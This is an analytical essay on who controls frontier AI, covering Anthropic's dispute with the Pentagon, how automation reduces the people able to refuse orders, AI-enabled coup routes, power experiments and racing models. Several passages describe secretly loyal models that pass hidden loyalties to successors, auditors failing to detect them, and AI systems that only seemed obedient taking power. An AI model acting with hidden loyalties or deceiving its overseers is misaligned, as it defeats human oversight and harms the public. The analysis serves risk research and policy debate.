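No charter or trust protects a company from its government. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone. Anthropic also has a longer dispute with the Pentagon over who may decide how the military uses Claude.

Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, while Anthropic argued that officials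 were punishing it for its views.

Two courts have reached opposite results. On August 27, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation and closed the case, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's security argument, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November. The two decisions don't strictly contradict each other, because the designations rest on different laws. This favours the government, since Anthropic has to defeat both designations to get rid of the label.

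The government's worry is reasonable up to a point. Anthropic did make Claude's answers worse for some customers in June without telling them individually, and an army has more reason than most customers to fear something similar. But this is a better reason for the Pentagon to buy a different model, or to demand a copy that Anthropic can't alter, than for a designation that also damages Anthropic's other business. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing at the Knight First Amendment Institute, cite the designation as a worrying example of government control over AI. They argue that an intervention needs a stronger justification if it comes before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses normal procedures.

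The designation also didn't force Anthropic to drop its conditions, though it penalized the company heavily for keeping them. Anthropic's refusal would keep frontier AI out of these uses only if every other supplier refused too, and those suppliers would know what had happened to Anthropic.

### Automation and the people who can refuse

Employees who receive an improper order can refuse it, work slowly, resign, or report it to a director, a journalist or a court. If AI does the work instead, fewer people have to agree to the order, and fewer people find out about it.

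Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If the project takes 50 people, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. If AI does most of the work and only five people know, the chance is 77%. Fear of dismissal has a similar effect. If it lowered each person's chance of reporting to 1%, a 50-person project would stay secret about 61% of the time. Real employees influence one another, so the exact figures don't mean much, but they show how quickly the chance of a report can fall when fewer people know about a project and those people are more afraid to report it.

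AI systems could refuse improper orders too, if their developers trained them to. But copies of one model will tend to respond to an order in the same way, so a thousand copies don't provide as many independent chances for an objection as a thousand employees do. The person giving the order might also be able to retrain the model to comply. Davidson and colleagues warn that secret loyalties could also spread without any other human knowing. A chief executive could have an AI workforce build them into the next generation of models, and those models could pass them on to their successors.

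Automation has gone furthest in programming. Anthropic disclosed in its October filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing the code themselves. If a reviewer spent the same total time on 45 times as much code, each line would get about 2% as much attention as before. So the engineers may still be able to refuse an order they know about, but they are more likely to miss something hidden in the code.

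Research is less automated, since Anthropic's estimate of 26% for August implies that people still led most of it. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so it is far from being just a chief executive with a data center. But the number of people who see a particular secret project matters more than the total, and that number could fall while the company is still hiring. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, and as a claim that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. Anthropic warns investors that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

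### What an outsider can find out

Anyone with a few hours can answer most of these questions from securities filings, court records and companies' own announcements:

1. Who elects and removes each director, and is every seat occupied?
2. How few people can cast a majority of the shareholder votes, and what happens if they disagree, leave or die?
3. Who can dismiss the chief executive, and can the chief executive replace those people first?
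4. Who can change the rules that answer the first three questions?
5. Do the directors who supervise safety also hold shares in the company or work for it?
6. Which suppliers and customers could the company not afford to lose?
7. Which officials have given the company orders, under what law, and did a court uphold them?
8. How many people does the company employ, and how much of their work does it say AI is doing?

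The fourth question is the hardest to answer for Anthropic, because the trust agreement isn't public. Outsiders can't check how many trustees must agree to remove a director. loops presumes that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust, but only the trust agreement could confirm this. The company's agreement with its early investors is also private, and may give those investors further powers.

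Spending is also hard to trace. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the draft prospectus Reuters saw in September left out the cost of Anthropic's safety research. Anthropic had said earlier that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. That figure is a poor guide to the full year because it covers only one week, and it doesn't measure how much influence the safety staff have over a release.

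The largest gap in securities filings is that they don't show who can use the unreleased models, who can switch off their safeguards, or whether one person could alter a model without a colleague noticing. Neither filings nor governing documents can show whom the staff would follow in a crisis. OpenAI's governing documents allowed four directors to remove Sam Altman, and they did so in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

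## Assessing the harm if a small group is in control

OpenAI's staff could overturn the board's decision in 2023 because the company couldn't run without them. The main argument for spreading control over AI is about what happens when leaders stop needing people in that way. It has four premises:

1. AI lets the people who control it do without much of the cooperation they now need.
2. The need for that cooperation is one of the main checks on abuse and error.
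3. Without this check, serious harm becomes more likely and harder to undo.
4. The dangers that dispersal adds are smaller, or people can manage them.

If all four claims are true, we should disperse control over frontier AI. The fourth depends on what many controllers might do, but we can test the others without knowing that. One claim can also be false when another is true. For example, someone might agree that machines will replace soldiers but doubt that soldiers ever did much to restrain dictators.

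### Replacing soldiers, officials and staff

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to run the government and workers to pay for it. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove that need. In all three, they assume AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as military strategy, weapons research and hacking. AI was far from that level when they wrote in April 2025.

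One way a small group could seize power is to train AI systems to obey a particular leader. A general has to earn soldiers' loyalty and can lose it, whereas an AI system's obedience depends on how somebody trained it. Davidson and colleagues expect strong pressure to make military and government AI follow the law, so they worry largely about haste and vague rules. In one of their scenarios, a country that fears a rival rushes to buy robot soldiers and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders. In another scenario, a company replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction, because managers think stricter ethical limits would harm productivity. The AI would help tamper with the next model if no law forbade it.

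The obvious safeguard is a clear rule, set before deployment, about when an AI system must refuse orders, but such a rule is hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, courts and ministers may disagree about what the law is. The system may also have less information about current events than a human soldier would, and the person giving the orders could lie to it.

Leaders could also keep the loyalty secret. Researchers have trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but in 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered this deception basic and easy to discover. A secretly loyal system would have to serve one person's interests flexibly in situations nobody had planned for, which is much harder than reacting to a few planted triggers. Auditors might be able to detect such loyalty by testing the model's behaviour, examining its internal activity and reading its training data. But they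 could fail if the developer had much better AI than they did, or refused them access, citing security or trade secrets.

Finally, a few people could have powerful AI that nobody else has. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have enough chips for about 10^23 calculations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computation as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between 1 million (10^23 / 10^17) and 10 billion (10^23 / 10^13) human-equivalent workers. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs, and the efficiency assumption is also uncertain. But even a million expert workers who never sleep would be an enormous staff for a handful of executives or officials. They could use it for political and legal strategy as well as weapons research, without asking any other human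 to take part.

These dangers would probably arise at different times. Obedient or secretly loyal systems threaten a government mainly after its armies and ministries start using them, and Narayanan and Kapoor have good reasons to expect this adoption to be slow. But exclusive access can arise inside a single laboratory, so a company or an official might gain an overwhelming advantage in planning and hacking while the country's army is still entirely human. An AI-enabled coup also might not require control of the whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening.

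### Gaining power through wealth or information

In the 80,000 Hours profile on extreme power concentration, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote that paper, later described two more routes, neither of which requires a coup.

One route to harm is economic. Governments have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and educated, because they then do more work and pay more tax. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, a government would have more reason to please the companies than the citizens. People could still vote, but a company might change the economy several times between elections.

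In the extreme case, one company or country would outgrow everyone else. No company currently earns as much as 1% of world output. Suppose one reached 1% and then doubled its output every year, while the rest of the world grew by 3% a year. It would have half of world output after about seven years and 99% after about fourteen. This assumes that nobody taxes the company heavily, copies its technology or takes it over, and that its trading partners don't grow faster by dealing with it. Those are big assumptions, and 80,000 Hours itself calls the economic routes quite speculative. The weaker claim, that governments will listen less to people whose work they no longer need, assumes much less.

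The other route is to interfere with what people know, since they can't resist a concentration of power they haven't noticed. Developers might keep their best systems secret, or AI might change things too fast for anyone without the best models to follow. People might come to rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that made them. Companies could also use AI to lobby each member of a legislature individually.

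80,000 Hours illustrates this with a fictional company, Apex AI. The US government puts all AI development under a council, on which Apex has three of nine seats, and Apex also supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI, the council's models predict economic collapse and the proposal fails. If the council decided by simple majority, Apex's three members could not pass or block a decision on their own. Counting votes would therefore leave out most of the company's power, which comes from deciding what the other six members believe.

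80,000 Hours says researchers have studied this route less than the others, and that nobody knows how persuasive AI can become. In June 2026, Anthropic secretly changed Claude's answers, which is a small example of such interference, though public criticism ended the secrecy within days.

### Why power might stay spread out anyway

Perhaps none of these routes would give a small group much more power. AI might never become much more persuasive than people, or it might not speed up its own improvement enough for any developer to get far ahead. Competition could keep giving customers better models. Voters, journalists and politicians would also try to keep the power they have, and most people who are powerful today would lose from someone else's takeover.

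The short frontier lag and the similar amounts of compute at several companies are some evidence for this view, although Anthropic's faster progress is a reason to doubt that either will last. The argument that powerful people will defend themselves is also fairly strong, if they can see what is happening and still do something about it.

80,000 Hours also suggests that people who want power may hesitate to use AI systems that could turn on them. This is less reassuring, because the risk would deter only those who recognised it. Davidson and colleagues note that someone could stage a successful coup with systems that only seemed obedient, and then lose power to those systems.

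The first premise is therefore a forecast about how much AI will be able to do and who will have it. It is already partly true of programming, but not yet of armies or governments. Forecasts of when it might become true vary widely. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 or 2116 for AI that could do all human work, depending on how the question described it. The survey predates most of the progress that makes the issue urgent now, so the later date deserves little weight.

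### Whether needing other people restrains leaders

People sometimes refuse orders, and it can matter a lot. Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals caused a public outcry, and Nixon was out of office within ten months. Davidson and colleagues also cite research showing that soldiers often refuse to take part in coups.

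A ruler's need for human cooperation is a real but unreliable check on power. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979 using human soldiers and officials. Needing an army can also make a ruler serve the army's interests at everyone else's expense. How much we lose if this check disappears depends on what replaces it. A machine that reliably refused illegal orders, for example, would be a better check than a frightened conscript.

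Economists have tested whether individual leaders make more difference when fewer people can restrain them, which is close to the second premise. This is hard to study because countries often change leaders in response to a crisis or a boom. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They found 57 usable cases between 1945 and 2000 and compared average growth in the five years before and after each death, excluding the year of the death.

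Growth varies from year to year anyway, so the question is whether it changed more than usual around the deaths. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of σ, chance alone gives the difference between two averages of *T* years a variance of 2σ²/*T*. If leaders differ in quality, and one standard deviation of quality changes growth by θ, then replacing one leader with another adds 2θ² to the variance. Dividing the actual variance by the variance expected from chance gives a ratio *J*:

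*J* = 1 + *T*θ²/σ², so θ = σ√((*J* − 1)/*T*)

Jones and Olken found that *J* was about 1.31. With a σ of 6 percentage points and five-year averages, θ is about 1.5 percentage points of growth per year. A country with a leader who is better than about five in six others would therefore grow 1.5 points faster than under an average one. For autocrats, *J* was 1.62 and the effect was 2.1 points, but they detected no effect for democratic leaders. Among autocrats, the effects were strong in countries without political parties or a legislature to contest the leader's rule.

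This supports the idea that institutions restrain leaders, although autocracies also differ from democracies in how they choose leaders and how easily they can remove bad ones. The sample is also small, so the study might have missed a modest effect of democratic leaders.

Jones and Olken did not find that unrestrained leaders are worse on average. Growth rose by 0.4 percentage points after autocrats died and fell by 0.5 points after democratic leaders died, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nor did growth change more favourably after the deaths of long-serving leaders. Some autocrats did terrible damage. In their data, China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year afterwards. But since the average change was near zero, other autocrats must have done better than their successors. Unrestrained rule seems to make economic growth more extreme in both directions,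 though growth is a poor guide to atrocities. They found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but wars are too rare for so small a sample to settle the matter.

### Experiments on power and corruption

The historian Lord Acton wrote that power tends to corrupt. To test this, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave Swiss business students power over other students' money. In the first of two experiments, 162 randomly chosen "leaders" each decided how to divide points worth real francs with one or three anonymous followers in the same room. By default, a leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. A leader could take 50 extra points, but this cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders could also choose to take 150 extra points, which cost the followers 180.

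Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later ran the same game with 149 leaders at another European university (*Does power corrupt the mind?*, 2019). The table shows how many leaders made one of the selfish choices. The figures for the Swiss experiment are predictions from a statistical model of the results.

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
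| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Having more options made leaders more selfish in both experiments, but having more followers did so only in the first. The effect of options was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues added back participants from sessions so small that leaders might have guessed who their followers were. They suggest that leaders may behave better when they can identify the people affected. If so, people who act through machines, far from anyone they harm, might behave worse than the students did.

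The game also doesn't separate the effect of power from the effect of temptation, because the fourth option offered three times the gain of the other selfish choice. When a leader with three followers took 50 points, each follower lost only 20, which may have seemed less serious than taking 60 from one person. The result therefore doesn't show that power changes people's character, but it is still relevant because anyone who controls very powerful AI would face far larger temptations.

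The second Swiss experiment comes closer to showing such a change. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students voted on what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% endorsed the selfish choice. Over the next fifteen rounds, 168 of them served as leaders, and some received more power along the way. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish choice, 47% of those with little power never made it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power. Students who scored high on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of extra power. The effect was stronger in people with more testosterone. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* found no link between testosterone and sharing in a similar game, but it didn't test what happens when people gain power.

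Research on feeling powerful gives a weaker result. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 48 papers with 14,871 participants and found that a temporary feeling of power had no significant overall effect on whether people helped others, though the effect varied with how visible the behaviour was to others. Many experiments create this feeling by asking people to remember a time when they had power, and Lammers, Dubois and colleagues found that the effects shrink or reverse when the memory is hard to retrieve. Lamprinakos, describing a 2024 study, reports that power can increase or reduce cheating, depending on what people are thinking about ethical behaviour at the time.

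These experiments make it unwise to rely on a leader's good record from a time when other people could still say no, although they don't establish that power makes everybody worse. They involved students and small sums, so we can't use them to estimate how often a head of state or chief executive would abuse control of AI.

### Abuse, error, legitimacy and variety

People who fear concentrated power often combine four arguments that rest on different assumptions. The argument from abuse assumes that some rulers will have bad motives. 80,000 Hours thinks this is especially likely after a power grab, because people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits. Rulers who start with good intentions may also stop looking after people they no longer need.

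The winners might instead be competent and kind, and might even have taken power reluctantly, to end a dangerous race. Jones and Olken's results suggest that some unrestrained leaders do well, but nobody has a reliable way to pick them in advance. *Leader Value Added*, a study of individual leaders' contributions to growth, notes that Jones and Olken's method shows that leaders matter in general but reveals little about any particular one. A supporter of a benevolent ruler also has to trust whoever inherits the position, or hope that the ruler never changes.

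A related objection is that autocrats repress people largely to stay in power, so a ruler whom nobody could remove would have less reason to ban free speech or torture dissidents. This may be true of a ruler who is secure and knows it. But such a ruler would have equally little reason to treat people well, and might still act out of spite or ideology. The years before the ruler felt secure could also be very violent, because rivals would know they were about to lose their last chance to remove the ruler.

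The argument from error applies even if the rulers mean well. They may misjudge a war, an economic policy or the safety of a new model, and it then matters whether anyone can notice the mistake and make them correct it. Jones and Olken's results fit this argument better than the argument from abuse, because they found larger differences between autocrats but did not find that autocrats did worse on average.

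Speed makes errors harder to correct. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the history of the last century happens ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. But a small group can often decide faster than a parliament and may also reverse mistakes faster. The risk of error is therefore a strong reason to let independent people examine decisions and stop dangerous ones, but a weaker reason to let more people launch risky projects.

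The argument from legitimacy is that a few people have no right to decide everyone's future without consent, even if the results are good. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of wrong domination. Someone who lives at another person's mercy isn't free, even if that person treats them kindly.

Material abundance could address the fear of mass poverty, but not the argument from legitimacy. 80,000 Hours accepts that advanced AI might let most people live better than the very richest do today, even without political power. If world output grew a hundredfold and the population stayed the same, a ruler who gave away 1% of it could keep everyone at today's average income. But people would depend on a gift that the ruler could withdraw, and they couldn't use votes, strikes or lawsuits to get it back.

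Legitimacy depends on more than the number of people in charge. A small council that voters can remove may have a better claim to decide than fifty companies that nobody elected. Someone who cares mainly about consent should therefore ask how the controllers got their position and who can dismiss them before asking how many there are.

The last argument is that if a few people shape the future, their tastes and moral views will count for more than everyone else's. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. With many people in control, some would probably think hard about what is right, try different ways of living and persuade others. A single ruler who took ethics seriously might reflect more than a divided society does, but would have much less varied experience to learn from.

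How much this matters depends on whether variety in values is good in itself or mainly a way to discover better ones. If it is mainly a way to discover better values, having more controllers helps only if they disagree about something important and can learn from each other. Adding a sixth American AI company to the five described earlier might greatly increase competition without adding much variety in values.

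### Why the harm could last

Tyrannies have usually ended because the people rebelled, the ruler died, allies turned on the ruler or a foreign power intervened, as Vietnam did when its army drove the Khmer Rouge from power in 1979. 80,000 Hours and Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could weaken all of these checks. People could not exert pressure by striking if machines did the work, and they would have little chance of winning an uprising against machines. A ruler who had replaced even close allies with AI would not have to fear a palace coup. AI systems could keep pursuing a ruler's goals after the ruler's death. And if one country gained control of the whole world, no foreign power would be left to intervene.

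A gamble on one ruler is far more dangerous when nobody can remove that ruler, as a rough calculation from Jones and Olken's figures illustrates. Suppose that an autocracy's luck with its leaders over a century is one standard deviation worse than average. Under one permanent ruler, it would grow 2.1 percentage points a year more slowly and end up almost 90% poorer than it would have been with average leadership. Equally good luck would make it much richer. If the quality of successive leaders is independent, the average quality of *n* leaders varies only 1/√*n* as much as the quality of one. With ten leaders, the same degree of bad luck would therefore slow growth by 2.1/√10, or about 0.7 points a year, and leave the country about half as rich as it would have been with average leaders. Nobody knows whether effects measured over five years would last for a hundred.

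Permanent rule is also the least certain part of the third premise. It requires AI systems that keep the same goals through many generations of models, and alignment is an unsolved problem. A ruler of one country would still have to deal with other countries, which might have powerful AI of their own. But if AI speeds up technological change, even a few years of unchecked control could do irreversible damage, for example by settling who owns most of the world's wealth or which weapons exist.

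### What experts expect by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the best available survey on the likelihood of such harm. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 participants, from 37 countries, answered up to three rounds of questions between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to democracy.

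On average, the experts gave "power centralization" an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures. The 95% confidence interval for this average was 12% to 25%. Of the whole panel, 23.5% put it among the three AI risks that worried them most. Only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often, at 26.8%.

The 18% covers inequality and the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as AI-enabled coups, so it is not the chance of a coup alone. The $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe is only about a thousandth of annual world output, so a large but recoverable economic loss would count. The experts gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with sensible precautions, which suggests that the threshold was low, the panel was unusually worried, or both. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer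 for such surveys may be more concerned than other experts. They also cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did.

The comparison between risks is more useful than the percentages themselves. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from concentrated power at 18%, close to the 21% they gave for weapons and cyberattacks. They also doubted that ordinary precautions would do much about it. Assuming companies and governments made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks, the experts lowered their estimate for concentrated power to 11%, and their estimate for competition between AI developers from 17% to 7%. Different experts rated each risk, and the averages are imprecise, so this contrast is only suggestive. One participant said concentrated power persists because the organisations developing AI are often the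 best placed to capture its benefits, which technical safeguards alone can't change.

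## Assessing the harm if many groups are in control

The case for spreading control over AI also depends on its fourth premise, that the dangers this adds are smaller than those of concentration, or that people can manage them. If many groups can build powerful AI, they may cut corners to beat each other, and one may do something all the others consider reckless. Criminals may also get hold of very capable models. How bad this would be depends partly on the number of groups, but more on what each can do without anyone else's agreement.

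### Racing against rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

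A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins if *e* is 0, and think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When μ is 5, the gap in skill between the best and worst possible teams is worth five times the advantage a team gets from dropping all its precautions.

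Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all the teams choose the same *s*, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it might have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

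*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

The chance of a disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. Adding teams raises the risk because a team that is unlikely to win risks little by making its own AI less safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability or everyone's. With an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

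| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners on safety if the runner-up is close behind, and the top two are usually closer in a larger field. But more teams can make the race safer if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against four others. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two once μ, which measures how much skill matters, is above about 3.8.

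The model helps show when competition is dangerous, but we can't use it to decide how many AI companies there should be. In the model, a lone team has nobody to beat, so it takes complete precautions and never causes a disaster. This ignores honest mistakes, which are one of the main reasons to want several independent people checking a decision. The model also treats AI development as a race with a single finishing line. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no developer's lead will be decisive, coming second is much less bad and teams have less reason to take risks.

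It also treats precautions only as a disadvantage, whereas Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks they can be an advantage. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Both effects are plausible. Recruits can reward the practices they can see, but they can't easily tell whether a company ran a safety test properly.

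Enmity may be easier to change than the number of teams. If five teams know nobody's capability and μ is 1, reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the risk from 60% to zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. But a team that expects the winner to rule over everyone else has good reason for strong enmity. Credible limits on what a winner could do with its AI might therefore make the race safer, even with the same number of teams.

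### When one actor is enough

Many independent actors can cause harm even if none of them is racing. Suppose each of *n* developers has a probability *p* of taking a harmful step, such as publishing the weights of a model that could help people make biological weapons. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 5%, that is 14% for three developers and 64% for twenty. The chance also rises with repetition. If three developers each face such a choice once a year for ten years, they make thirty choices, and the chance of at least one harmful step is 79%.

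Even if these developers all mean well, one of them may do harm by mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine people who care only about the common good but estimate the value of an action with some random error. Each acts if their estimate is positive. The most optimistic person therefore decides for everyone, and is more likely to be badly wrong in a larger group. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead, but the chance that at least one of four people does so is about 50%. Similarly, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who wrongly thought that a few rabbits could do little harm.

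The formula overstates the risk if the developers' mistakes tend to coincide. If twenty developers all relied on one safety test and always reached the same decision, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 5%, the same as for a single developer. Most real cases would be less extreme. Suppose the shared test is misleading 10% of the time, and each developer has a 41% chance of going ahead when it is misleading and a 1% chance when it is accurate. Each developer's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of the twenty goes ahead is 26%, rather than the 64% the formula gives. However, a misleading test would lead about eight of them to go ahead at once.

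Developers can also make each other more reckless, because one that expects somebody else to publish a dangerous model anyway may see little point in holding back. If this raised *p* from 5% to 10%, the chance for twenty independent developers would rise from 64% to 88%. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues say this set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed.

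Letting fewer people act reduces the chance of a mistake, but having many people decide together reduces it more. Under the same assumptions as before, the chance of a mistake is 58% if any one of five people can go ahead, 16% if one of them decides for the group, and only 3% if all five vote and the majority decides. American microbiologists did something similar to deciding together in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain experiments on recombining DNA until they could discuss the dangers. They kept to the moratorium until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

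Giving everybody a veto causes the opposite problem. If each of twenty governments independently has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a good safety rule, there is a 64% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution. So anyone who wants to let more groups block dangerous training runs should avoid also giving each group a veto over safeguards.

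Critics object that lone dissenters have done much good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, mentions Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle seems to condemn Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. But they reply that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons, in which case the curse happened to push them closer to the right amount of dissent. The objection matters for AI because an employee who exposes a secret project also acts without colleagues' consent.

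The essay accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but says altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor in it. Rotblat and the staff of the *Progressive* magazine are counterexamples. The magazine's staff worked out how the hydrogen bomb functions and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Whether others can undo a mistake seems a better guide to when the curse matters than whether most people disapprove of the action. The curse is therefore a strong argument against letting each developer decide alone whether to publish the weights of a really dangerous model, because nobody can recall them afterwards. It is a weak argument against independent research or criticism, since scientists can refute a bad theory.

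### Restricting capabilities or preparing for their spread

If a single release can do great damage, governments can try to limit who gets the capability (nonproliferation) or prepare society for its spread (resilience). Derek Thompson leans towards nonproliferation. He thinks AI's risks are unlike those of older technologies because models develop abilities their makers didn't foresee, so the government may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. In their reply, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call such measures "extraordinary" and argue that they have far greater downsides than people realise.

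An extraordinary measure acts on predicted harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible and bypasses normal government. A ban on releasing a model, for example, burdens its maker and all its honest users because a criminal might misuse it. A policy can have only some of these features, so Kapoor and Narayanan place policies on a scale. They put voluntary testing before release fairly low on it and consider export controls on chips modest. Licensing every capable model would be much higher.

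These marks are good for comparing how unusual policies are, but they don't measure whether a policy is worth having. Waiting for proof of harm makes sense when the harm is a few hacked websites, but much less sense when the proof would be an engineered pandemic. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes right, so the disagreement is largely about how likely such disasters are and whether cheaper defences would prevent them.

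Kapoor and Narayanan's main practical objection is that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint. It worked to some extent for nuclear weapons because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is very hard to make, though it also took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation. They say AI has no such physical bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and rivals catch up within months. That is only partly right, because training a frontier model still takes huge numbers of scarce chips, which inspectors could look for. But once somebody has published or stolen the weights, copying them takes no rare material, so the comparison with uranium works better for preventing a model from being built than for containing it afterwards.

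Kapoor and Narayanan think encryption is a better comparison. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later officials undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example shows that governments can badly misjudge a technology with both good and bad uses. But encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that can break into a hospital's computers is more dangerous to other people. Officials could be wrong about encryption and still be right about such a model.

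A more relevant example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. They helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems and companies that wanted to protect software paid for much of the work. But a fuzzer usually finds only the flaw, and a person still has to turn it into an attack. The newest AI models can do much of that too, which reduces the skill an attacker needs.

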